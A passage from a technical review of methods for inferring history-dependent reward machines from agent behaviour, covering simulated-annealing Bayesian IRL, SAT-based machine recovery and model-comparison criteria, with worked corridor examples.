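| Any other reward | (1 − p_r)/(G − 1) |
| Transition that stays in its node | p_t |
| Transition to another node | (1 − p_t)/(n − 1) |

Topper and colleagues set the prior probability that a reward is zero (p_r) to 3/4 and the prior probability that a transition stays in its node (p_t) to 3/5. They exclude machines with unreachable nodes. They also exclude the machine whose rewards are all zero, so the method always attributes some reward to an agent, even one that chooses at random.

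### Simulated annealing

Earlier Bayesian methods for Markovian rewards drew many rewards from the posterior and averaged them. It isn't clear what the average of two reward machines would be, so Topper and colleagues look for the single best one by simulated annealing, a random search that accepts many bad moves at first and fewer later.

The search starts from a random machine R₁. It proposes a neighbour R₂ by changing each table entry with some probability, always making at least one change, and moves there with probability

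min(1, [P(D | R₂)/P(D | R₁)]^(1/T) · P(R₂)/P(R₁))

T is the temperature of the search and is separate from the agent's temperature λ. A high T shrinks the differences in likelihood, so the search can move away from a machine that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Both T and the probability of changing an entry fall as the search proceeds. In early trials Topper and colleagues changed one entry at a time, but the search got stuck.

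Standard simulated annealing would also apply the exponent 1/T to the prior. Topper and colleagues apply it only to the likelihood, because a large α makes likelihood ratios so extreme that the prior would otherwise have hardly any effect. When the search ends, the method returns the visited machine with the highest P(D | R)^(1/T) · P(R), with T at its lowest value.

Suppose the corridor record has 20 choices at Middle after the agent visited Left and 20 after it visited Right, and the agent alternated on 19 of each 20. A "one-way" machine has the same nodes as the true machine but gives reward only for reaching Right after Left. With γ = 0.9 and α = ln 19, the true machine predicts 95% alternation after either end. The one-way machine predicts 84% after Left and 79% after Right. After Right, going back to Left has value only because it makes the next reward possible.

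The record is 28 times as probable under the true machine, but the one-way machine has three times the prior probability because it has one more zero reward. At T = 1, the search would accept a proposed move from the true machine to the one-way machine about 11% of the time. At T = 10, the likelihood ratio shrinks from 28 to 1.4, and the search would always accept the move. If the lowest T were above about 3, the wrong machine would get the better final score.

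The choice of α matters just as much. If the observer doubled α, the true machine would predict 99.7% alternation. The one-way machine would predict 96% and 93%, which is closer to the record, so the record would be 47 times as likely under the one-way machine as under the true one. Topper and colleagues tune α through trial runs and advise raising it if the chosen machine fits badly.

### Results in three gridworlds

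Topper and colleagues tested the method in three small grids of cells:

- Recharge: the agent must reach a charging station without touching lava. If it steps in water, it must dry off on a towel before charging.
- Coffee: the agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. Each move has a 10% chance of slipping sideways.
- Two coffees: one machine makes weak coffee, worth 1 at the office, and another makes strong coffee, worth 2.

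They set α to 50 throughout, ran each search three times and kept the machine with the best score. They then trained a learner on that machine's rewards and measured its average return under the true reward over 100 episodes.

| | Recharge | Coffee | Two coffees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Recorded episodes | 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Steps per episode | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines sampled per search | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
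| Search temperature, first to last | 500,000 to 200 | 100,000 to 300 | 1,000,000 to 50 |
| Expert's average return | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Learner's average return | 1.0 | 0.68 | 2.0 |

The learner could beat the expert because the expert made random mistakes, whereas the learner fully optimised the inferred reward.

A learner can get these returns even when the inferred machine is wrong. The machine was exactly correct in the coffee gridworld, but with two coffees it had one wrong transition. If the agent stepped on a decoration while carrying strong coffee, the machine moved to the node for weak coffee instead of ending the task. The learner never stepped on a decoration, so the error didn't lower its return.

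In the recharge gridworld, the inferred reward machine rewarded charging even when the agent was wet. The search had missed the rule that requires the agent to remember crossing water, but the learner still earned a perfect 1.0 because its best route crossed no water. A memoryless policy could also have earned 1.0, since the best route in a deterministic grid never visits the same cell twice. If the only route to the charger crossed water, this learner would charge while wet and earn nothing.

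Topper and colleagues explain that the expert rarely charged while wet, so the record had little evidence about charging in that state. The final score may have made this worse by raising the likelihood to the power 1/200, which gives 25,000 recorded actions the weight of 125. In a three-node machine, each transition that leaves its node lowers the prior by a factor of 3, so adding one improves the score only if it raises the likelihood by a factor of more than 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵. Thousands of actions with α = 50 can produce such a factor, but a rule that affects only a few of the actions may not.

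The one-way machine in the corridor would also pass a test based on returns. A learner that fully optimises the machine's reward has to go back to Left before it can be rewarded at Right again, so it always alternates. It would do better than the 95% expert under the true reward.

### Tasks with a yes-or-no outcome

The recharge gridworld comes from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017). They infer a specification, which is a rule for whether a complete run accomplishes the task. This is a history-dependent reward with only two values, so it could not represent the difference between weak and strong coffee.

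Their score compares the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random. If a fraction q of N demonstrations satisfy a specification and random actions satisfy it with probability r, the log of its score is

N · [q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r))]

provided that q is at least r. In the corridor, random choices satisfy "alternate on the first four visits to Middle" one time in 16, so five successful demonstrations give it a score of 5 ln 16, or about 13.9. "Reach an end" scores zero because every run satisfies it.

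This score favours the narrowest task that the demonstrations satisfy. A specification that accepted only the recorded runs would score highest, so the method depends on a limited list of candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues supplied 930, built from four tile colours and a few temporal operators. They also supplied the part of the task that the robot already knew, which was to recharge and avoid lava, and the logical relations among the candidates. From five demonstrations, the method recovered the missing rule about water exactly. It took about 95 seconds and needed the random success rate for only 172 of the candidates.

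Topper and colleagues say that their method compares favourably with this one, but they did not run the two against each other. They argue from computing time. The older method must first establish which specifications imply which others, and with millions of possible machines there would be trillions of pairs to check, which they estimate would take weeks or months. That is a good reason not to use it on their search space, but it doesn't show which method recovers the right task more often when both can run. In the one gridworld that both papers use, the older method found the rule about water and the newer one missed it, although the older one was given much more help.

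The 2017 model also treats the agent as if it could foresee random events. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, replaced it with a soft-optimal policy over histories. They gave the learner six demonstrations of the recharge task without telling it that one had failed. The learner compared eight hand-picked specifications, including "no task". Relative to "no task", the log-likelihood of the demonstrations was 4 under "recharge and avoid lava" and 27 with the rule about water added. The water rule, which requires extra memory, therefore made the demonstrations about ten billion times as probable. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how to choose the candidate specifications and set their priors.

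### When the number of nodes is unknown

Topper and colleagues gave the search the possible reward values and the true number of nodes in each gridworld's reward machine. The published method therefore can't be used to infer whether there is one node, which would make the reward Markovian over the labels, or several. They list this as a limitation and suggest adapting reversible-jump sampling, which allows the number of parameters to change during a search.

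Comparing the method's scores for one node and two nodes would not settle whether the reward depends on the current state or on history. A larger machine can copy a smaller one by using two nodes that behave identically, so the best likelihood never falls as nodes are added. The prior as it stands does not help, because its factors are meant for machines of equal size. In a one-node machine every transition must stay in the node, yet the prior would still include a factor of 3/5 for each label.

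A fair comparison would need a prior over the number of nodes and a normalised prior over the machines of each size. For each size, the observer would add up the posterior probabilities of all the machines instead of using only the best one, and would set T to 1 to give the evidence its full weight. The value of α would have to be fitted for each machine or averaged over, since the wrong value can reverse a result, as it did in the corridor. The one-node model should also allow rewards for actions. Otherwise a memoryless agent, such as the one that switches between two rooms, could appear to need memory.

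*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) partly meets this need for yes-or-no tasks. Its search, also a form of simulated annealing, doesn't fix the number of nodes. It minimises the length of a binary description of the automaton plus the "surprise" of the demonstrations (minus the log of their probability), so an extra node lowers this total only if it reduces the surprise by more than it lengthens the description.

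The search also proposes new automata in a more informed way than changing table entries at random. Suppose an agent slips into water and then goes out of its way to visit a drying tile. This detour would be surprising if going straight to the charger accomplished the task, so the search marks the direct route as a failure and looks for small automata consistent with that label. Given two complete demonstrations, it inferred that the agent must dry off before recharging. When it was also told that the task involved recharging and avoiding lava, it needed only one incomplete demonstration and fewer than six iterations to find a probable automaton.

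The learner still had the tile colours, the transition probabilities and a fixed setting for how reliably the agent acts. Some of the automata it found differed from the true one but scored exactly the same, because they led to the same behaviour in that grid. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations.

Topper and colleagues say the 2017 paper is the only work they know of that solves roughly the same problem. However, besides the 2021 search, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022) had already combined Bayesian IRL with a type of reward machine.

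*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses a Dirichlet process to model demonstrations from a mixture of experts with different rewards. Under this prior, the number of expert types can grow with the data. A similar prior might handle an unknown number of nodes in a reward machine, but it would also have to cover the transitions between nodes.

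### Learners that receive more than behaviour

Some methods find the structure of a task with queries. In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) use L\*, a standard algorithm for learning an automaton this way. Each query tests whether a sequence of subgoals completes the task. A demonstrator tries the sequence, and the environment returns yes or no. After a yes, the demonstrator also provides demonstrations. The learner then builds an automaton and fits a reward to the demonstrations, with the automaton's node as part of the state. If the resulting policy fails too often, the learner searches for a sequence that the automaton misclassifies and starts another round of queries.

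They compared this with ordinary memoryless IRL and with IRL that used one memory bit per region type to record whether the agent had visited that type. In the hardest task, an aerial vehicle had to visit regions of types 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 0 again. In ten new environments, the full method succeeded 96% of the time, the version with memory bits 11% and memoryless IRL 0.3%. The bits could not show whether the vehicle had visited a type 0 region once or twice. In an easier task, the rates were 95%, 93% and 0.2%, so the memory bits were enough.

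The results show how badly a memoryless learner can do on a task that needs memory, and that a learner's memory has to record the right things. But Memarian and colleagues designed the tasks to need memory, and they measured success at the task rather than how well each reward explained the demonstrations. The yes-or-no answers also reveal part of the true reward, which an observer who has only trajectories would never see.

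Other learners receive their extra information in advance. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026), the user supplies a safety rule along with the demonstrations. Every run that breaks the rule is a negative example, which excludes the trivial specification that accepts all behaviour. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* replaces random search with constraint solving. It requires the agent's action probabilities after each history and an upper limit on the number of nodes.

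Work on robots has focused on finding the labels. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, assume that subgoals are the situations that recur most often in demonstrations, and find them by clustering similar states. Each node of their automaton stands for the set of subgoals completed so far, and each transition has a probability that reflects how often the demonstrators chose it. The method requires a list of the groups of features that could define a subgoal. It infers preferences about the order of the steps, but does not infer a reward function.

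*Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) applies the same idea to images of a simulated robot arm stacking and placing blocks. The method learned from one to six demonstrations per task, all from a scripted expert, using a pre-trained image network and clustering thresholds tuned for each task. It found the correct order of subgoals in all five tasks, but Baert and colleagues assigned the reward themselves, giving 1 for reaching the goal and adding potential-based shaping to encourage progress.

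A machine with several nodes is not evidence that the reward depends on history here. Each node corresponds to the last subgoal reached, and an image of a half-built pyramid shows which blocks are in place. A Markovian reward function over the images could therefore reward the finished pyramid without memory. The nodes make the task easier to learn by dividing it into stages.

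## Recovering a reward machine by logical constraints

Topper and colleagues had to specify the number of nodes in the reward machine for their search. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Mohamad Louai Shehab, Antoine Aspeel and Necmiye Ozay infer this number from the agent's behaviour. They look for pairs of histories that end in the same state but after which the agent acts differently. A constraint solver then finds the smallest machine that sends the two histories in every such pair to different nodes. The observer has to know the environment's transition probabilities, the label of every state and an upper limit on the number of nodes.

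### Action probabilities after each label history

The method starts from what Shehab and colleagues call a prefix tree policy. For every state s and every sequence of labels σ that can lead there, this policy gives the probability π(a | s, σ) of each action a. The sequence runs from the label of the first state to the label of s.

Suppose the agent acts on a reward machine, and let δ*(σ) be the node that the machine reaches after reading all of σ. The agent's policy in the product MDP has one set of action probabilities for each pair of state and node, so

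π(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δ*(σ)).

The label history affects the agent's choice only through the node. The observer knows the left side of the equation and has to infer δ* from it.

In the corridor, the labels are the names of the cells and the agent has a choice only at Middle. Its prefix tree policy there begins as follows:

| Labels so far | Last end | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Left, Middle | Left | 95% |
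| Left, Middle, Left, Middle | Left | 95% |
| Left, Middle, Right, Middle | Right | 5% |
| Left, Middle, Right, Middle, Left, Middle | Left | 95% |
| Left, Middle, Right, Middle, Right, Middle | Right | 5% |

Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent if their soft-optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy in the given environment. They aim to recover a machine that is policy-equivalent to the agent's, since no further behaviour in that environment could narrow the choice among such machines. Equivalent machines may name their nodes differently or assign rewards that differ by potential shaping. They may also differ on label sequences that the environment never produces, an ambiguity that *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes as well. The corridor agent never spends two steps in a row at Middle, so its behaviour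 cannot show how its machine would respond to "Middle, Middle".

### Histories that must lead to different nodes

The method relies on the lemma that if the agent's action probabilities in some state s differ between two histories, then the two histories lead to different nodes. To prove this, suppose both histories led to the same node u. By the equation above, the action probabilities in s would be π(a | s, u) after either history, so they could not differ.

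Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example. The first and third rows of the table form one, because the agent goes right 95% of the time after "Left, Middle" and 5% of the time after "Left, Middle, Right, Middle".

A single negative example rules out the one-node machine, because that machine sends every history to the same node. It also rules out every Markovian reward over the same states, even one that depends on the action, because a soft-optimal agent with such a reward has a memoryless policy. This is the earlier check for memorylessness applied to label histories, under the same assumptions that the agent is soft-optimal, its runs never end and the probabilities are exact.

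The converse of the lemma is false, since two histories with the same action probabilities may still lead to different nodes. The earlier agent that visits each end twice before changing over goes right from Middle whether its last two ends were Left and Left or Left and then Right, so these two histories are not a negative example. But if the agent then reaches Right in both cases, it will next go right again in the first case and left in the second, so the longer histories are a negative example. A machine that sent the original histories to the same node would also send the longer ones to the same node, because it would read the same labels from there. Similar reasoning shows that the agent's machine needs four nodes, one for each combination of the last two ends.

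The lemma applies to the agent's own machine, so that machine has at least as many nodes as the smallest machine that separates every pair, and it may have more. For example, the coin-tossing agent with a shaped bonus for alternating has a two-node machine, but its behaviour contains no negative examples, so the method would return a machine with one node.

### Finding the smallest machine

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes true-or-false variables and conditions on them, and either finds values that meet every condition or proves that none exist. If a random search such as simulated annealing finds no machine, one may still exist.

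Shehab and colleagues use one variable for each combination of a node i, a label p and a node j. The variable is true if label p moves the machine from i to j. One set of conditions requires each label to move the machine from each node to exactly one node. To express a negative example, they arrange the variables for each label p in a zero-one matrix B_p, with a 1 in column i and row j if p moves the machine from i to j. They multiply a vector marking the starting node by the matrices of the labels in σ, in order. The result has its only 1 at node δ*(σ). For each negative example, a condition requires the vectors for the two histories to have their 1s in different places.

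The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the negative examples among all histories up to a chosen length, called the depth.
2. Give the solver the conditions for a machine with one node.
3. If no solution exists, add a node and try again.
4. When a solution exists, build the product MDP and copy the recorded action probabilities to its pairs of states and nodes.
5. Fit rewards that make those action probabilities soft-optimal.

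In the corridor, the solver rejects a one-node machine once the depth reaches four labels. Of the 64 possible two-node transition tables, twelve separate all the negative examples of up to four labels, including one for a machine that records only whether the agent has ever reached Right. That machine fails at six labels because it is in the same node after "Left, Middle, Right, Middle, Left, Middle" as after "Left, Middle, Right, Middle", although the agent's preference has reversed.

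Four tables remain with histories of six labels, and longer histories rule out none of them. Two are the machine that records which end was visited last, differing only in which node has which name. The other two also switch nodes whenever they read Middle. This makes no difference in the corridor, because exactly one Middle separates consecutive visits to an end.

An optional condition, the non-stuttering assumption, excludes the last two. Under this assumption, if a label moves the machine to a node, reading the same label again leaves it there. A machine that switches nodes at every Middle violates this. The assumption suits tasks in which it doesn't matter how long the agent stays in one place, but would be wrong for a task such as "stay on the charger for three steps". When it holds, the observer can treat "A, A, B" and "A, B" as the same history and keep only the shortest version of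 each negative example.

### Fitting rewards to the nodes

With the nodes in place, the remaining problem is ordinary IRL in the product MDP. The soft-optimal choice rule gives one equation for each action in each pair of state and node:

λ log π(a | s, u) = E[ρ(u, L(s′)) + γV(s′, u′)] − V(s, u)

The unknowns are the machine's rewards ρ and the values V. The equations are linear in both, so linear algebra can solve them. Shehab and colleagues use a linear-algebra method that they helped develop in 2024.

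The corridor has six equations, one for each row of the product MDP's table, and ten unknowns (six rewards and four values), so four numbers remain free. Setting every value to zero gives the log-policy reward, while another choice gives the original rewards of 1 and 0. The method can therefore recover the machine's nodes and transitions up to renaming and still leave many possible reward functions.

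Shehab and colleagues prove that, with enough depth, the machine they return is policy-equivalent to the agent's. Their proof covers the nodes and their action probabilities, but assumes that the last step succeeds. That step allows a reward to depend only on the node and the next label, and sometimes no such reward fits. For example, the agent that switches between rooms X and Y 80% of the time has a memoryless policy, so there are no negative examples and the solver stops at one node. With only one node, no reward for entering a room can explain the switching. Letting the reward depend on the action solves the problem.

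### How long the histories have to be

A prefix tree policy has infinitely many histories, but the solver can use only finitely many. A machine that passes every test up to depth 10 might fail on a history of length 11. Shehab and colleagues prove that testing histories of up to |S|·u² labels is enough to rule this out, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the maximum number of nodes in any machine under consideration.

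The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a candidate machine separates all the negative examples up to that depth but sends a longer pair of histories, σ and σ′, to the same node, even though the agent acts differently after them in some state s. When the agent's true machine and the candidate both run on σ, each step gives a triple of the environment's state, the true machine's node and the candidate's node. There are at most |S|·u·u such triples.

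If σ is longer than |S|·u², some triple must occur twice, and we can cut out everything between the two occurrences. The shorter history ends in the same triple as before, and it is still possible because the environment is in the same state at both ends of the cut. Repeating the cuts brings the length down to |S|·u² or less. The same argument applies to σ′.

Each shortened history leads to the same true node as its original, so the agent still acts differently in s after one than after the other. Both also lead to the same candidate node. They are therefore a negative example within the permitted depth that the candidate fails to separate, which contradicts the assumption.

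To test for a Markovian reward, the observer needs only shorter label sequences than to find the whole machine. The candidate has a single node, so there are only |S|·u triples, and if any negative example exists, there is one with at most |S|·u labels. In the corridor, with at most two nodes, the limit is six labels for this test and 12 for finding the whole machine. The first negative example appears at four labels, and the transitions are settled at six.

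Without the upper limit u, no depth would be enough, since a machine could count any number of visits to Middle before its rewards changed. An observer who finds no negative examples up to depth |S|·u can conclude that the policy is memoryless only if the agent's machine has no more than u nodes. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* proves the same bound of |S|·u² for an observer who doesn't know the labels.

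If the solver finds no machine with u nodes or fewer, either the limit is too low or the labels leave out something that matters to the agent. Suppose the observer of the corridor labels both ends "end". Every run then has the same label history, and the observer averages over agents that have been to different ends. The averaged probability of going right is 95% on the first visit to Middle, 9.5% on the second and about 86% on the third. It moves towards 50% without repeating, so every further visit requires another node. An inferred machine that keeps growing with the depth is therefore a sign that the labels are too coarse.

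### Results when the policy is known exactly

In the first set of experiments, Shehab and colleagues computed the soft-optimal policy for a known reward machine, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and gave the method the policy's exact action probabilities. To list every machine that fitted, they ran the solver repeatedly, adding a condition after each solution to exclude it.

In the first task, the agent patrols four rooms, A, B, C and D, in order. The second task adds a hallway between the rooms. In the third, a robot moves three coloured blocks among three piles and must build configurations a, b and c in that order. The fourth uses the same blocks but includes a configuration to avoid.

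| | Patrol | Patrol with hallway | Stacking | Stacking with a forbidden configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 16 | 9 | 60 | 60 |
| Largest number of nodes | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Bound on depth | 256 | 144 | 540 | 960 |
| Depth used | 6 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Negative examples | 7,264 | 241,435 | 31,656 | 24,763 |
| Solver time (seconds) | 0.81 | 2.86 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Machines that fit | 6 | renamings of the true one | 2 | over 1,000 |

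The six solutions for the patrol task are the same machine with different node names. The starting node is fixed, and the other three can be named in six ways. The two solutions for the stacking task also differ only in their node names.

The non-stuttering assumption greatly reduces the amount of work. Without it, the patrol task has 168,341 negative examples, 23 times as many as with it, and the solver takes about seven seconds. Shehab and colleagues report that the larger saving is in translating the negative examples into conditions for the solver. They made the assumption in all later tasks.

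Depths of six to nine were enough for the first three tasks, although the bounds run into the hundreds. The bounds cover the worst case, in which only extremely long histories reveal the machine. A patrolling agent's behaviour reveals its whole reward machine within a few rooms. Adding the hallway lengthens the shortest history that reaches the last node from A, B, C to A, hallway, B, hallway, C.

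An observer can sometimes confirm that a shallow depth is enough. The agent's machine satisfies the conditions at every depth, so it is always among the solutions. If all the solutions are policy-equivalent, they are therefore policy-equivalent to the agent's machine, and longer histories are unnecessary. The observer has to make this check with the largest allowed number of nodes, because with fewer, the agent's machine might not be among the solutions. At a depth of three labels in the corridor, for instance, the only one-node solution is wrong.

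Shehab and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated two-joint robot arm that has to reach three poses. They divided its joint angles and speeds into about 17.4 million states. The bound would be about 70 million steps even for a two-node machine, but a run lasted only 160 steps. They trained the arm with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and did not compute a soft-optimal policy, which isn't needed to find the nodes. The lemma requires only that the agent's actions depend on the history through the node. Soft-optimality matters when the observer interprets the nodes as part of a reward and fits numbers to them.

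### When success and failure look the same

The fourth task shows what the method cannot recover even from a perfectly known policy. The robot must build configuration a and then b without passing through a forbidden configuration d. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through d, it receives 0.2 straight away and nothing afterwards. The true reward machine has four nodes, one each for the start, having built a, success and failure.

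Every action earns 1 in the success node and 0 in the failure node. The robot's choices no longer affect its reward in either node, so a soft-optimal robot picks its actions uniformly at random. A robot that has built a and then b therefore behaves exactly like one that built a, passed through d and then built b. This means the two histories are not a negative example, and neither are any of their continuations.

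With four nodes allowed, more than 1,000 machines fit, because the solver has two nodes in which the robot acts at random and no condition governs the transitions between them. Even under the non-stuttering assumption, four labels allow 81 sets of transitions within such a pair. Different entry points and renamings of the nodes multiply the number further.

A three-node machine that merges success and failure into one final node also fits. The method adds nodes one at a time, so it would return this machine. In the recharge gridworld of Topper and colleagues, more data might have revealed the missing rule about water. In the stacking task, the robot's later behaviour shows no sign of the forbidden configuration, however long the record.

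The robot shows its aversion to d before reaching it, by how it chooses between routes to b and routes to d. A three-node machine can explain these choices with one-off rewards. At γ = 0.9, an endless reward of 1 per step is worth 10 when the first 1 arrives, so a single reward of 10 for reaching b and 0.2 for reaching d produces the same behaviour. An observer can't tell from the policy whether the robot is rewarded for having succeeded or for the moment of success, or whether d is a failure or a smaller success. A second discount factor would separate some of these possibilities, because at γ = 0.5 the endless reward is worth only 2, while the one-off reward is still worth 10.

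### Estimating the policy from demonstrations

In practice, an observer has a finite number of demonstrations and must estimate the prefix tree policy by counting. For each state and label history, the estimated probability of an action is the share of visits on which the agent took it. The journal version of the paper extends the method to this case.

Estimates almost always differ a little, even if the true probabilities are equal. If a coin-tossing agent in the corridor went right 52 times out of 100 after one history and 47 times out of 100 after another, an observer who treated any difference as real would record a negative example. Shehab and colleagues therefore apply a probability threshold, α, set to 0.05 in their simulations, before they accept a difference as real.

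A standard bound gives a rough estimate of how much data such a test needs. After n visits, the true probability of going right is within √(1.84/n) of the observed share, with at least 95% confidence. For the agent that alternates 95% of the time, ten visits after each of two histories are enough to keep the two confidence intervals from overlapping. An agent that alternated 55% of the time would need about 740 visits after each.

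These visits must follow the same label history, so long histories require many runs. A thousand runs in the corridor give a thousand choices at the first visit to Middle. By the tenth visit, those runs are split among 512 possible histories, which leaves about two choices per history on average. A likelihood method such as that of Topper and colleagues avoids this problem by pooling all the visits that a candidate machine assigns to the same node.

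Shehab and colleagues measured how the number of fitting machines falls as the data grow, using simulated demonstrations of 20 steps each:

| Demonstrations | Stacking: negative examples | Stacking: machines that fit | Forbidden configuration: negative examples | Forbidden configuration: machines that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 | 130 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 | 1,680 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 | 4,771 | 4 |

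In the ordinary stacking task, 5,000 demonstrations cut the list to four machines, the true one and a single rival, each under two names. The rival differs in one transition. If the robot builds a, then b, then a again, the true machine stays where it is, while the rival goes back a stage. The robot rarely returns to a while pursuing c, so excluding the rival took between 100,000 and a million demonstrations.

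When the task included a forbidden configuration, a million demonstrations were not enough to identify the reward machine. The one incorrect machine that remained ignores the forbidden configuration if the robot reaches it after the first stage. A negative example could rule this machine out by comparing how the robot behaves when it returns to the first configuration with and without having passed through the forbidden one. Such histories fit within 20 steps, but the robot moves at random among 60 states after the forbidden configuration, so it seldom returns to the right place by the right route.

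The two kinds of error in the estimates have opposite effects. If a real difference falls below the threshold, a condition is lost and more machines stay on the list, which may include a one-node machine even though the agent's actions depend on history. A chance difference that passes the threshold adds a false condition, which the solver can satisfy only by separating histories that belong together. One false condition is enough to reject the one-node machine, and a few may well occur in thousands of comparisons.

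In their simulations, Shehab and colleagues solved the ordinary satisfiability problem for each dataset, so the solution had to respect every difference that passed the threshold. An observer who expects false negative examples could instead use weighted MAX-SAT, in which some conditions are optional and the solver minimises the total weight of those it breaks. The rule that every label moves every node to exactly one node would stay compulsory, while the negative examples would become optional, so a few false ones would no longer determine the result. However, a one-node machine would then always be a possible solution, although it would break every negative example. The observer could therefore no longer find the number of nodes by adding them until a solution exists, and would have to decide how much weight of broken conditions justifies another node.

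## Comparing how well the two kinds of model fit

Adding a node to a reward machine never worsens its best fit. To decide whether a second node is justified, an observer therefore needs to compare how much it improves the fit with how much a useless node would improve it by chance.

### What a Markovian model predicts when the agent has a memory

Suppose an agent's choice depends on its state s and on a memory node u. The memoryless policy that fits its behaviour best is an average over histories:

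π̄(a | s) = Σ_u P(u | s) π(a | s, u)

where P(u | s) is the share of visits to s on which the memory is in node u. A Markovian reward that may depend on the action can reproduce this average, but no Markovian reward can fit better.

The alternating agent is in each node on half of its visits to Middle, so it goes right 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 5% = 50% of the time. The Markovian model therefore gives every turn a log-probability of ln 0.5 = −0.6931. The two-node machine gives a probability of 95% to the turn the agent usually makes in each node and 5% to the other, so its average log-probability is 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 = −0.1985. This is higher by 0.495 nats (units of natural logarithm) per decision. Over 100 decisions the difference is 49.5 nats, which makes the record about 3 × 10²¹ times as probable under the machine as under the Markovian model.

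The gain depends on the record as well as the agent, because an observer can detect that behaviour depends on history only if the agent reaches the same state by different routes. If the observer kept restarting the agent at Left, so that 90% of its choices came after Left, the Markovian model would predict 86% right turns and the machine's gain would fall to 0.21 nats per decision. If every choice came after Left, both models would predict 95% right turns and the gain would be zero.

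### Three penalties for extra memory

Held-out log-likelihood is the most direct criterion. The observer fits each model to part of the record, then adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the rest. If a model includes an unnecessary probability, its estimate partly fits chance patterns in the first part that don't recur in the second. Estimating that probability from m decisions lowers the held-out log-likelihood by about 1/(2m) nats per decision.

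For an agent that alternates only 55% of the time, knowing the last end provides 0.005 nats of information per decision, so the second node improves predictions on average once m exceeds about 100. Confirming the improvement takes about 1,600 held-out decisions. The difference between the models' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.1 nats per decision, so the expected gain does not reach twice its standard error until then.

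Holding out whole runs is safest, because if the observer removed only single choices at Middle, the next cell in the run would reveal each missing choice.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) fits each model to the whole record and then subtracts a penalty:

score = ln L̂ − (k/2) ln n

Here L̂ is the highest likelihood the model can reach, k is its number of free parameters and n is the number of decisions. Many papers multiply the score by −2, so that lower is better. *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (Schwarz, 1978) derived the score from a Bayesian calculation for large samples, using only the leading terms, which do not depend on the prior.

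In the corridor, the Markovian model has one free probability and the two-node machine has two. With 100 decisions, the penalty for the extra parameter is ½ ln 100 = 2.3 nats, far less than the gain of 49.5. If the agent alternates 55% of the time, the gain doesn't exceed the penalty until about 650 decisions, when both are about 3.2 nats. The share of alternations varies from record to record, so at that length the machine scores better only about half the time. It scores better 95% of the time with about 1,900 decisions.

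For this comparison, k should count the action probabilities that can vary independently in a model, not its rewards. The two-node machine has six rewards, but potential shaping and impossible steps make most of them redundant, so they can produce only two independent probabilities at Middle.

The third criterion is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the record averaged over the model's prior. Suppose the agent starts at Left and makes 100 choices, switching 48 of 50 times after Left and 47 of 50 times after Right, and that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The two-node model then leads by 46.5 nats. Its lead is 49.5 nats on best fit alone and 47.2 after the BIC penalty, so the marginal likelihood in effect penalises the second probability by 3.0 nats.

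Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the log marginal likelihood equals the average held-out score per data point, summed over every possible size of the held-out set. A tenth of the terms in this sum use, on average, less than 5% of the available training data. The last term uses none, so it measures only how well the prior predicts the data.

A vague prior can make a good model score below a worse one. Fong and Holmes generated 100 points around a sloping straight line and compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic. With a moderate prior on the coefficients, the line had the highest log marginal likelihood, at −156.3 compared with −158.8 for the constant. When they raised the prior's variance from 1 to 10,000, the line's score fell to −160.8 and the constant scored highest. They suggest training each model on some of the data,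 for instance 10%, before scoring begins. In this example, that gave the line the highest score again.

The same problem arises with rewards. If the observer of the corridor widened the prior range for the size of the machine's reward from 0–10 to 0–1,000, the marginal likelihood would fall by a factor of 100, or 4.6 nats. That wouldn't matter for the agent that alternates 95% of the time, but it could reverse the result for one that alternates 55% of the time.

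BIC penalizes a machine for its probabilities but not for the search that found its transitions. Of the 64 two-node transition tables in the corridor, four sort the visits to Middle by which end the agent visited last. If all 64 are equally likely beforehand, choosing those four adds a penalty of ln 16, or about 2.8 nats, which raises the number of decisions needed at 55% alternation from 650 to about 1,270. Similarly, an observer who tries thousands of machines and keeps the one with the best held-out score needs fresh data to measure how good it is.

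The criteria also differ in how often they accept a useless node. For an agent that tosses a coin at Middle, BIC selects the two-node model about 3% of the time with 100 decisions and 0.2% of the time with 10,000. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each decision from all the others, selects it about 16% of the time regardless of the number of decisions. Fong and Holmes cite a 1993 proof that leave-one-out doesn't reliably select the right linear model either, even with unlimited data. BIC, a marginal likelihood with a sensible prior, or large held-out sets are therefore better for finding out whether the agent has a memory, rather than just predicting its next move.

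### A model with memory but no reward

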